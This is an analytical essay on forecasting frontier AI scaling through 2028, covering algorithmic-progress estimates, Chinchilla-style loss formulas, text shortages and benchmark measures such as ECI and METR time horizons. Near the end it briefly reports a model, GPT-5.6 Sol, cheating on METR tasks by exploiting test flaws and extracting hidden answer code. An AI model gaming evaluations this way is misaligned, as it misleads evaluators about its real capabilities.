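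The gain also depends on server memory. Nesov thinks a sparsity of 30 will become practical for the largest models only with servers that arrive in 2028. If those servers are late, developers could still do the run but would lose the extra factor of 2. He assumes sparsity won't increase further by 2031, so this source of growth would stop.

The multiplier of 6 does not apply to a comparison with GPT-4. Nesov assumes that models of GPT-4's generation already had a sparsity of about 8, so only the factor of 2 is new.

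### From GPT-4 to 2028

A common calculation takes the rate of 3 times a year and applies it from GPT-4's training in 2022 to 2028:

3⁶ × 1,000 = 729 × 1,000 ≈ 730,000

On this estimate, the 2028 model will use nearly a million times GPT-4's effective compute. Counting five years instead of six lowers the multiple to about 240,000.

Nesov expects far less. Around the start of 2025 he guessed that pretraining methods had improved about threefold since GPT-4, and he thought a total improvement of 5 to 10 times was plausible by 2028 or 2029. With 1,000 times the raw compute, that would give 5,000 to 10,000 times GPT-4's effective compute.

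The table shows how much the choice of multiplier matters. Each row assumes that raw compute grows 1,000-fold.

| Estimate of the multiplier | Gain per year | Gain over six years | Effective compute relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov | 1.3 to 1.5 | 5 to 10 | 5,000 to 10,000 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 730 | 730,000 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 | 47,000 | 47 million |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 1 million | 1 billion |

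Differences in the annual rate compound over six years. Epoch AI's interval runs from 2 to 50 times a year, which gives a six-year multiplier of 64 at the low end and about 16 billion at the high end. Epoch AI doubts that changes in model design can account for multipliers this large. At 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are fairly similar.

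The estimates are closer together over a shorter period. From mid-2026 to 2028, two years at 3 times a year would turn the 15-fold increase in raw compute into a 135-fold increase in effective compute. Nesov's figure is 20- to 30-fold.

### Why the totals differ

The rate of 3 is an estimate for 2012 to 2023, a period that includes the invention of the transformer. GPT-4 is already a transformer, so the rate can continue only if developers keep finding improvements of similar value. There is some evidence that they can. Ho and colleagues (2024) attribute only about a fifth of the total gain to the transformer and found no slowdown after it appeared. The work on scale offers another explanation for the lack of a slowdown. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, the measured multiplier would have kept rising as runs became larger, even without new inventions.

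The estimates also count different things. Nesov compares methods on the same training data and leaves out post-training, while Epoch AI counts both better data and post-training. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text, and Epoch AI finds it plausible that such changes account for most of the measured progress. It also cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on certain science and mathematics tests by as much as if they had used about 10 times the training compute. These gains are real, but Nesov thinks they are limited and will not keep growing with larger pretraining runs. For instance, a developer can select the best text for a small model, but a much larger run needs far more text than the best sources contain.

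The MIRI figures measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability at lower cost, rather than progress at the frontier. Catching up is easier because developers can train on the output of the best existing models and already know that the result is possible.

Epoch AI notes that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach known capabilities but doesn't give a developer access to higher ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the ability of the larger model BERT with about 3 per cent of the compute, but someone had to train BERT first. A rate of 16 to 60 times a year may help predict when a small company can match today's best model, but it should not be applied to the largest run of 2028.

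For predicting the results of pretraining, Nesov's range is the safer choice. It is a guess, but the part that comes from sparsity has experimental support, and the rest requires only another factor of 2.5 to 5 over six years. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, improvements that work equally well at every scale also contribute a total factor of only 2.6 by 2023. A reasonable figure for 2028 is therefore about 10,000 times GPT-4's effective compute. A total near a million times could still be right for the finished model if data and post-training keep improving quickly, but part of that gain would not come from larger pretraining runs.

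### Double counting

Forecasters can easily count the same improvement twice, and the error is hardest to notice when the gain grows with scale. Suppose a method multiplies effective compute by 10 in small runs and by 30 in large ones. A scaling law fitted to models that already use the method includes this growing advantage in its predictions. If a forecaster then adds a historical rate of algorithmic progress, which also rose because runs became larger, they count the advantage twice.

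Faster training can cause the same error. FlashAttention, a more efficient way to compute attention in a transformer, lets a chip complete more operations per day without reducing the number the model needs, so it belongs in the estimate of raw compute. The switch from BF16 to FP8 also belongs there, and neither should be counted again in the multiplier.

Reinforcement learning creates a similar problem because many estimates of algorithmic progress count only pretraining compute. If a developer doubles its total training compute by adding reinforcement learning, the resulting improvement appears in these estimates as algorithmic progress. A forecaster who also includes reinforcement learning in raw compute then counts the improvement twice.

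Multiplying gains that were measured separately can overstate their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues tested changes one at a time, including the switch from LSTMs, and the product of the gains was 21.7. With all the changes in one model, the gain was only 7.9. Gains on different tasks cannot be multiplied, so a tenfold saving on mathematics followed by a tenfold saving on programming does not make a hundredfold saving on either.

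### Testing raw and effective compute separately

These problems affect what counts as a negative scaling result. Suppose the 2028 run uses 15 times the raw compute of the 2026 models, and a forecaster expects better methods to raise that to 135 times the effective compute. If the new model is only as good as the 2026 methods would have produced with 15 times the compute, the forecast of effective compute was too high by a factor of 9. But the added raw compute improved the model as much as the scaling law predicted, and the shortfall arose because the methods did not improve.

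The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the forecaster expects a 30-fold increase in effective compute, a factor of 15 from raw compute and a factor of 2 from sparsity, and the model performs as expected. If its methods turn out to have a multiplier of 6 rather than 2, the 15-fold increase in raw compute was worth only a factor of 5, and the forecaster would miss that scaling fell short.

Testing a claim about raw compute therefore requires models that share methods and data quality and differ mainly in size, like the Llama families. Testing a claim about effective compute also requires a multiplier measured before the large run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as the improvement that compute does not explain. If they do this using the large run itself, any disappointing result will look like slow algorithmic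 progress, so no result could count against scaling.

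## Predicting the loss, and what happens when text runs short

To tell whether a larger pretraining run fell short, we need a figure for what it should have achieved. The most precise figures are for the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted the standard formula to more than 400 models at DeepMind in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, known as the Chinchilla paper after the model they trained to test its predictions.

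### The formula

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five quantities are constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

E is the irreducible floor, the loss that would remain for a perfect model trained on unlimited text. It is above zero because nobody can fully predict language. For example, many words could reasonably follow "I really like". The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text. These two penalties make up the excess loss, the only part that scaling can reduce.

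Each penalty shrinks as a power law. With α at about 0.35, doubling the number of parameters cuts the second term by 21 per cent and leaves the third, the penalty for limited text, unchanged. A developer who enlarges only the model therefore gains less and less. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, a developer with a fixed compute budget who doubles the model has to halve the text. The loss is lowest when the two penalties are roughly equal.

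### How it corrected the earlier law

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute. It concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer following this rule would train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. Developers largely followed it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

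Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, parameters and training text both grow as compute to the power 0.5, so ten times the compute means 3.2 times as much of each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, 5.76e23 FLOP, but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of texts. It also scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, against Gopher's 60 per cent.

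Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's error came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters, because Kaplan had not adjusted its schedule to the length of each run. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed possible causes one at a time, using more than 900 training runs. The exponent for model size started at about 0.85. Counting the operations in the model's last layer lowered it to 0.70, and shortening the warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60. Switching to Hoffmann's schedule changed it only slightly, to 0.57. Tuning the batch size and other settings separately for each model size gave about 0.50, even without Hoffmann's schedule.

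*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes much of the discrepancy to Kaplan's omission of the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, combined with the small scale of the experiments. Both explanations involve choices that distort small models more than large ones, which tilts the fitted line. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the recommended model size grows 155-fold under Kaplan's rule and 32-fold under Hoffmann's.

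### The corrected constants

Hoffmann's published constants contained errors of their own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 245 of the training runs by reading the positions and colours of the dots in one of the paper's charts. They found that the published formula fitted these results poorly. The program that fitted the constants had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed, and rounding had made the errors worse. The published uncertainty ranges were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. After setting aside five outliers, Besiroglu and colleagues obtained

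loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658

These constants imply that a compute-optimal model needs about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann's team had used for Chinchilla. The original constants implied about 70.

### Working the example

If a developer always uses the best split between model size and text, the excess loss is proportional to compute raised to the power

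−αβ ÷ (α + β) = −0.178

Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the excess loss by 10^−0.178, or 0.66, a cut of about a third. Increasing it a thousandfold multiplies the excess loss by 0.29, a cut of about 70 per cent. The table applies the formula to a run of GPT-4's size, one of 1e27 FLOP and one at the central estimate for 2028. It assumes dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

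| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Excess loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2e25 | 0.45 trillion | 7.5 trillion | 0.084 | 1.901 |
| 1e27 | 3.3 trillion | 50 trillion | 0.042 | 1.859 |
| 2e28 | 15 trillion | 220 trillion | 0.024 | 1.842 |

The total loss falls by only 3 per cent between the first row and the last, because most of it is the floor. In terms of probability, the typical chance the model gives to the correct next token rises from 14.9 to 15.9 per cent. (These losses cannot be compared with the 0.91 that OpenAI reports for GPT-4. Loss depends on the test text and on how a developer divides it into tokens, and OpenAI's differ from DeepMind's.)

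The calculation extrapolates far beyond the data. The largest fixed compute budget in Hoffmann's experiments was 3e21 FLOP. GPT-4 used almost 7,000 times as much, and a run of 2e28 FLOP would use almost 7 million times as much (6.8 orders of magnitude).

At that distance the floor is the weakest part of the estimate. Its standard error is 0.03, which is larger than the excess loss of 0.024 predicted for 2028. Its value also depends on details of the fit. It is 1.69 with Hoffmann's constants, 1.82 in the refit, and 1.89 if Besiroglu and colleagues keep the five outliers. With Hoffmann's constants, the predicted loss at 2e28 FLOP is 1.738, which is below the lowest loss the refit allows.

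The relative improvement varies less across the three fits. They predict that ten times the compute cuts excess loss by 30 to 36 per cent, and that a thousand times cuts it by 66 to 74 per cent. But nobody can measure excess loss without knowing the floor. A developer could measure the fall in total loss from GPT-4's compute to 2e28 FLOP, which the three fits predict will be between 0.045 and 0.085.

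### What happened at larger scale

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes the best-known successful prediction. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to smaller models trained by the same methods, none of which used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the large run began, it used this curve to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code. This is good evidence that a power law can hold over four orders of magnitude of compute when the methods stay the same, although it comes from the company's own account of a single model.

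Meta did a similar study for Llama 3 in 2024. It trained models with budgets from 6e18 to 1e22 FLOP, found the best model size at each budget and extrapolated to 3.8e25 FLOP. The extrapolation gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta trained a model of almost exactly that size. The study gives the formula weaker support than OpenAI's prediction does, because Meta used it to choose how to divide compute between model size and training tokens, and did not train a differently proportioned model at full scale for comparison. It also put the best ratio at about 40 tokens per parameter, twice Chinchilla's. That is at the upper end of the range of 4 to 40 that Besiroglu and colleagues consider consistent with their fit at 1e26 FLOP and above.

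More detailed experiments have found a systematic error in the Chinchilla formula. Its data term, B ÷ D^β, does not contain N, so additional text reduces the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 models for *Predictable Scale* and found that the benefit of more text does depend on model size. Because the Chinchilla formula averages over this difference, it fits well in the middle of the range but predicts too low a loss for models trained on little text and too high a loss for those trained on a lot.

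Li and colleagues proposed a formula called Farseer, in which B and β change with model size. They used it to predict the loss of six runs outside the fitted range, including one with 25 billion parameters. Its average error was 0.50 per cent, compared with 2.68 per cent for the Chinchilla formula. At a loss of 1.86, an error of 2.68 per cent is 0.05, almost as much as the whole improvement of 0.059 that the refit predicts between GPT-4 and 2028. Some of the error would cancel in a comparison of two models if the formula overestimates both losses or underestimates both.

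Researchers at Meta have since confirmed the flaw but not the solution. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, kept the Chinchilla formula and raised the sum of its two penalties to a power k, which makes the effect of text depend on model size:

loss = E + (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^k

On their own training runs, this extra constant cut the error for the largest held-out models from 5.17 to 0.70 per cent. On Farseer's data, it cut the error for the largest models only slightly, from 2.46 to 2.31 per cent. The Farseer formula did worse than Chinchilla's in most of the tests that used the full set of runs. In predicting the loss of models trained on more text, for example, it was off by 4.13 per cent on Farseer's own data, compared with 1.98 per cent for Chinchilla's.

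The choice of formula also affects how much text a large run needs. In Farseer, the best number of tokens per parameter keeps rising with compute, while in Skaling it stays constant if α and β are about equal. Videau and colleagues calculate that their formula and Chinchilla's give ratios that differ by a factor of 100 at frontier scale.

### Why a power law can fail

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes a fitted power law as summarizing one regime without identifying the mechanism behind it.

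Different curves can fit the same data well and then diverge beyond it. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to 117 models trained on computer code. Chinchilla's formula had an average error of 1.03 per cent and a loss floor of about 0.2, while Farseer's had an average error of 0.82 per cent and a floor of zero. Kaplan's law for compute had no floor either, though Kaplan and colleagues wrote that performance must flatten out eventually. On their curve, a thousandfold increase in compute would cut total loss by 29 per cent, about ten times the relative cut in the refit.

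*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions also became worse as the compute gap between the fitted models and the predicted ones widened. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted a power law and a curved alternative to Hoffmann's smaller models, then used each to predict the losses of the 24 models with more than 4 billion parameters. The power law was off by 1.34 per cent on average and the curved alternative by 0.79 per cent. Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed some curvature at their highest compute budgets, which suggested that they might still be overestimating the best model size.

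Even a formula that fits perfectly applies only to the conditions of the experiments. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that changing the training method or the data can change the curve. The data are the more immediate concern for 2028. Hoffmann's team trained every model on less than one full pass through its text, so the formula assumes that each additional token is new.

### How much text the 2028 run would need

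Hoffmann's paper already suggested that text could run short. The largest model in its compute-optimal table has 10 trillion parameters and would need 1.3e28 FLOP and 216 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on less than a tenth as many tokens.

Mixture-of-experts models need more text for the same compute, because a developer can use the operations that sparsity saves to process more tokens. Vladimir Nesov starts from Llama 3's ratio of 40 tokens per parameter. Based on experiments from January 2025, he estimates that the best ratio of tokens to active parameters is three times as high at a sparsity of 8 (120 tokens per active parameter) and six times as high at a sparsity of 30 (240 tokens).

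At a sparsity of 30, D is therefore 240 × N, and a run of 2e28 FLOP satisfies

6 × N × 240 × N = 2e28

which gives N ≈ 3.7 trillion active parameters and D ≈ 900 trillion tokens. The table compares this with less sparse models trained with the same compute.

| Model design at 2e28 FLOP | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Tokens wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, Besiroglu's constants | 14 | 15 trillion | 220 trillion |
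| Dense, Llama 3's ratio | 40 | 9.1 trillion | 370 trillion |
| Sparsity of 8 | 120 | 5.3 trillion | 630 trillion |
| Sparsity of 30 | 240 | 3.7 trillion | 900 trillion |

Nesov assumes that a developer has at most 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text. Every design in the table would need more than that, and the sparsest would need 4.5 times as much. If the best ratio also rises with compute, as Li and colleagues argue, the gap is even wider.

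The 200 trillion figure is an assumption, since the leading companies do not publish the size of their text collections. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That estimate includes the benefit of training on the same text several times, so the number of unique tokens is smaller. The estimate is compatible with Nesov's figure but too uncertain to confirm it.

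By Nesov's ratios, 200 trillion tokens are enough for runs of up to about 2e27 FLOP at a sparsity of 8, but only 1e27 at a sparsity of 30. The largest models of 2026, at an estimated 1.3e27 FLOP and a sparsity of 8, would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, which would put them among the last models trained with enough text. Past scaling results come from runs for which developers could always add new text, and the runs of 2027 and 2028 would be the first large ones to need more than is available.

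### Training on the same text again

The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same text more than once, with each full pass through the dataset called an epoch. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Muennighoff and colleagues, found that training for up to about four epochs gave nearly as low a loss as training on the same number of new tokens. Later epochs helped less and less, until further repetition added almost nothing. Their scaling law replaces the number of tokens with an effective number that levels off as repetition increases, and makes the same adjustment for parameters beyond what the data can support.

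Repetition becomes harmful when a model memorises its training text. Its loss on that text keeps falling while its loss on new text rises, which is called overfitting. Developers counter it with regularisation, methods that make memorisation harder. The most common is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step.

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (June 2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues trained a model of 257 million parameters repeatedly on 100 million tokens. Using much stronger weight decay than usual and retuning the settings lowered its loss from 3.88 to 3.42. They then added a second training task, predicting the next token with some of the preceding ones hidden at random. In a model of 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the second task helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much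 unique text, though it required more computation for every step.

If that factor held in 2028, it would reduce the shortfall from 4.5 to about 3.5. But Xu and colleagues used at most 400 million unique tokens in their experiments, and a developer with 200 trillion would have 500,000 times as many.

In their experiments, having less unique text raised the loss more for larger models. The Chinchilla formula implies the same increase for every model size, so forecasts that use it may predict too low a loss for very large models trained on too little text.

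### The estimate with the shortfall

A developer can make up for missing text with more parameters, more epochs or both. Nesov splits the shortfall equally between them, so a 4.5-fold gap requires about 2.1 times as many active parameters and 2.1 epochs. The 2028 model would have 7.9 trillion active parameters out of 240 trillion and would process 420 trillion tokens drawn from 200 trillion unique ones. Training for 2.1 epochs is well within the four that Muennighoff and colleagues found nearly harmless.

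Without a shortage, the run would have 30 times the effective compute of the 2026 models. The refitted formula gives a rough estimate of how much of this remains when text runs short. In the favourable case, repeated text is as good as new text, and the only penalty comes from training a larger model on fewer tokens than the best split requires. The excess loss is then about 4 per cent higher than without a shortage, which is equivalent to losing a sixth of the compute. In the unfavourable case, repeated text is worthless, so the developer uses each token once and puts the remaining compute into a larger model.

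| Case | Active parameters | Epochs | Effective compute relative to 2026 | Cut in excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough unique text | 3.7 trillion | 1 | 30 times | 45 per cent |
| Repeated text as good as new | 7.9 trillion | 2.1 | 25 times | 44 per cent |
| Repeated text worthless | 17 trillion | 1 | 14 times | 38 per cent |

Nesov's estimate of 20 times corresponds to a cut of 41 per cent. The shortage of text would therefore cancel at most roughly the gain from the added sparsity, and the predicted loss would still fall substantially. This calculation ignores the higher cost of running the larger model for customers.

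The result depends more on the supply of text than on the value of repetition. With 100 trillion unique tokens instead of 200 trillion, the effective increase would be about 7 to 20 times. The calculation uses exponents from small dense models and the formula that, according to Xu and colleagues, understates the penalty for large ones, so even the lower figures in each range could be too high.

The shortage grows after 2028. By Nesov's figures, a run of 2.2e29 FLOP in 2031 would need 15 times the available text. Splitting the gap in the same way would mean training for 3.9 epochs with 3.9 times the compute-optimal number of active parameters. That is close to the point where the penalty for repeating text starts to grow, so later runs would need other sources of data.

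### Synthetic, multimodal and user data

Developers can produce synthetic text, for example by having a model paraphrase existing documents. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models trained on repeated and paraphrased text. Models with the same loss did equally well on other tasks, whichever kind of text they had trained on. This suggests that an improvement in loss from paraphrasing is as useful as any other.

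It does not establish how far paraphrasing can extend the supply of text for a frontier run. The largest model in the experiments had 600 million parameters. When the researchers fitted the law to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and predicted the loss of larger ones, the typical error was about 8 per cent. They consider this a successful transfer, and it may be accurate enough for deciding how much text to paraphrase. But the error is more than twice the 3 per cent improvement that the Chinchilla refit predicts for a thousandfold increase in compute. Paraphrases also repeat the information in the original documents, so a second version of a page is unlikely to be worth as much as a new page.

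Images, audio and video could supply many more tokens than text. Nesov's 200 trillion already includes them, since he supposes that only about half of the total is text, so adding multimodal data to his figure would count it twice. The loss formulas above come from models trained on text and code, and they can't be used to convert video tokens into an equivalent number of text tokens.

AI companies also collect data from their users, including code written with their assistants. This source is growing and competitors cannot copy it, but outsiders do not know how large it is or how much of it the companies may use for training. *Scaling Laws for Code* reports Chinchilla constants that imply the best amount of data grows 4.2-fold for every tenfold increase in compute, compared with about threefold for ordinary text. A model trained mainly on code would therefore exhaust a given number of tokens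 sooner.

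## Predicting capability from compute

A developer can accurately forecast a larger model's loss and still be badly wrong about its abilities, such as whether it can repair a program.

### From loss to test scores

Many tasks fail if any one of a long series of steps is wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability p and its errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task with probability p^20. Its success rate on the whole task is 1 per cent when p is 80 per cent, 12 per cent when p is 90 per cent, 36 per cent when p is 95 per cent, and 82 per cent when p is 99 per cent. As the model's reliability on each step steadily improves, its score on the whole task stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly.

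A similar jump occurs when a task needs several skills and the test gives marks only for a complete answer. A model that lacks one skill scores no better than a model that lacks them all, so its score jumps when it learns that skill. Once a model answers nearly every question correctly, the test is saturated and further improvement barely raises the score.

Post-training also changes how much of a base model's ability is visible. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with the best post-trained models of equal pretraining compute. The base models scored close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, but far below them on competition mathematics and instruction following. Larger base models also quite often scored lower than smaller ones, so a base model's disappointing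 scores are weak evidence about how capable its developer can make it through post-training.

### The best score a budget can buy

Zhang and colleagues therefore tried to predict the best score that developers can reach after post-training from a given amount of pretraining compute. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations of open models on six benchmarks and ran more than 2,000 new ones. For each benchmark, they fitted a curve that 98 per cent of the models with a given compute should fall on or below:

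score = y₀ + L ÷ (1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest score and L is the distance from y₀ to the ceiling. The constants a and b set where the curve rises and how steeply. Using the 98 per cent level instead of the highest score keeps a few unusual models from determining the curve's shape.

To test whether the curves hold over time, they divided the models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted a curve to each of the first three, and checked it against models from the next period. The table shows the score each curve predicts for a model trained with 1e24 FLOP, a twentieth of the GPT-4 baseline.

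| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 1e24 FLOP | Stability over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Difficult reasoning puzzles | 70 per cent | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42 per cent | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge in many subjects | 56 per cent | Stable |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54 per cent | Stable |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83 per cent | Some drift |
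| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54 per cent | Strong upward drift |

On the four stable benchmarks, the share of newer models on or below the old curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, more than the intended 2% of newer models scored above the curve.

The difference between knowledge and mathematics is clearest in small models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, over the period they studied, the best attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 per cent in mathematics, but only from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test on which larger models kept their lead. Knowledge tests are therefore better for detecting an effect of pretraining compute, because new training methods have changed their scores less.

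The stability test is better at detecting when newer models outperform the old curve than when they fall short of it. If newer models all fell far short, the share below the curve would rise only from 98 to 100 per cent, an error of 2 points. The researchers' other measure of error penalises a curve that is too low 49 times as heavily as one that is too high. The researchers also tested each curve only within the range of compute it was fitted to. Their results are good evidence that compute predicts attainable scores among open models of similar size, but they cannot show whether the curves hold at 2e28 FLOP.

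### The claim of 1 to 2 points per tenfold increase

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) claims that each tenfold increase in compute now adds only 1 to 2 percentage points on MMLU-Pro. Shukla drew an S-shaped curve through two models, Llama 3 70B at about 1e24 FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 1e25, using an exponent from the Chinchilla paper. The curve reaches 90 per cent at 1e25 FLOP and levels off near 95 per cent.

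The headline figure applies to only one part of this curve. Shukla calculates that a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 points at 1e25 FLOP, 3 points at 1e26 and less than 1 point beyond 1e27.

A score with a ceiling has to flatten in this way even if the model keeps improving at the same rate. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute triples the odds of a correct answer. A model that starts at 50 per cent then goes to 75, 90, 96 and 99 per cent, so the gains shrink from 25 points to about 2. Shukla's curve would look much the same whether or not the underlying ability was levelling off. He tried several other curve families and took their agreement at high compute as support, but those families have ceilings too.

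The two compute figures are also doubtful. Llama 3 models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the parameter formula gives more than 6e24 FLOP for the 70-billion version, over six times Shukla's figure. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, the predecessor of Opus 4.1, is 15 times his figure for Claude 4.1. With these values, the curve would flatten at about ten times as much compute. The two models also come from different companies and years, so the improvement attributed to compute includes the effects of everything else that changed between them.

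Shukla is right that MMLU-Pro scores have little room left to rise. Someone who only needs a model to answer questions of that kind will gain little from a larger one.

### Measures without a low ceiling

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests, using the 2025 method of Ho and colleagues, to avoid the ceiling of any single test. When older tests saturate, harder ones replace them, and results from models that took both are used to put the scores on a common scale. The method makes no assumption about how ability grows with time or compute. Globaia, a website that charts the index, explains that the units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that only differences between models are meaningful. Earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI adds new results.

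According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Almost none of this increase came in the first year, since Claude 3 Opus scored 0.3 points above GPT-4 in February 2024. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR estimates how long each of its software tasks takes a human expert, usually by paying people to do it. It then has a model attempt every task six times and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.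 It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not the model's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The table compares the two measures. The horizons come from different versions of METR's task collection, so small differences between them mean little.

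| Model | Release | ECI | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | A few minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | About 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | About 12 hours |

The last figure is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that the tasks are nearly saturated. The scale has no upper limit, but METR's collection has few tasks long enough to test the newest models. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) had 228 tasks, 31 of which took a person eight hours or more. If a model completes most of these, too few failures remain to determine where its success rate falls to 50 per cent. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements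 above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

Even below that limit, the published numbers may be too high. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting errors in the human task times could shorten the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though it could not exclude any reduction from 0 to 60 per cent. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

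Both measures also favour well-defined tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge their work as a whole. METR (2026) reports that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. He also argues that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A forecast on either measure therefore predicts test performance, and practical usefulness may grow more slowly.

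### Why a trend over time is not a return to compute

The ECI rose by 36 points between GPT-4 and mid-2026, while the compute of the largest runs grew about 60-fold. If compute caused the whole rise, each tenfold increase would have added 20 points. But developers also changed their methods and data and added large-scale reinforcement learning.

The Llama families give a better estimate. Meta trained all the sizes in a family on the same text, so their compute differs in proportion to their parameters. Llama 2 gains 15 ECI points from 7 to 70 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in compute. Llama 3.1 gains 14 points from 8 to 405 billion parameters, a 51-fold increase in compute, or about 8 points per tenfold increase.

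Among the Llama 3.1 models, the gain falls from 11 points per tenfold increase in compute between the two smaller models to 5 points between the two larger ones. This could be an early sign of diminishing returns, but the scores of the two larger models differ by less than their margins of error. Meta also enlarged the models without training them on more text, which wastes some of the added compute. A reasonable central estimate is 8 points per tenfold increase, with a range of 5 to 15.

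Post-training alone can move the index by a similar amount. DeepSeek-R1 scores almost 7 points more than DeepSeek-V3, with the same pretraining.

AI progress can speed up for reasons other than training compute, as it did at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes 80 per cent of it to the use of AI in research.

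The size of this acceleration is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and a drop to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. If the conclusion is right, someone who compared only the dates and scores of Anthropic's models could mistake the effect of better research tools for a higher return to compute.

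### What slower compute growth would do

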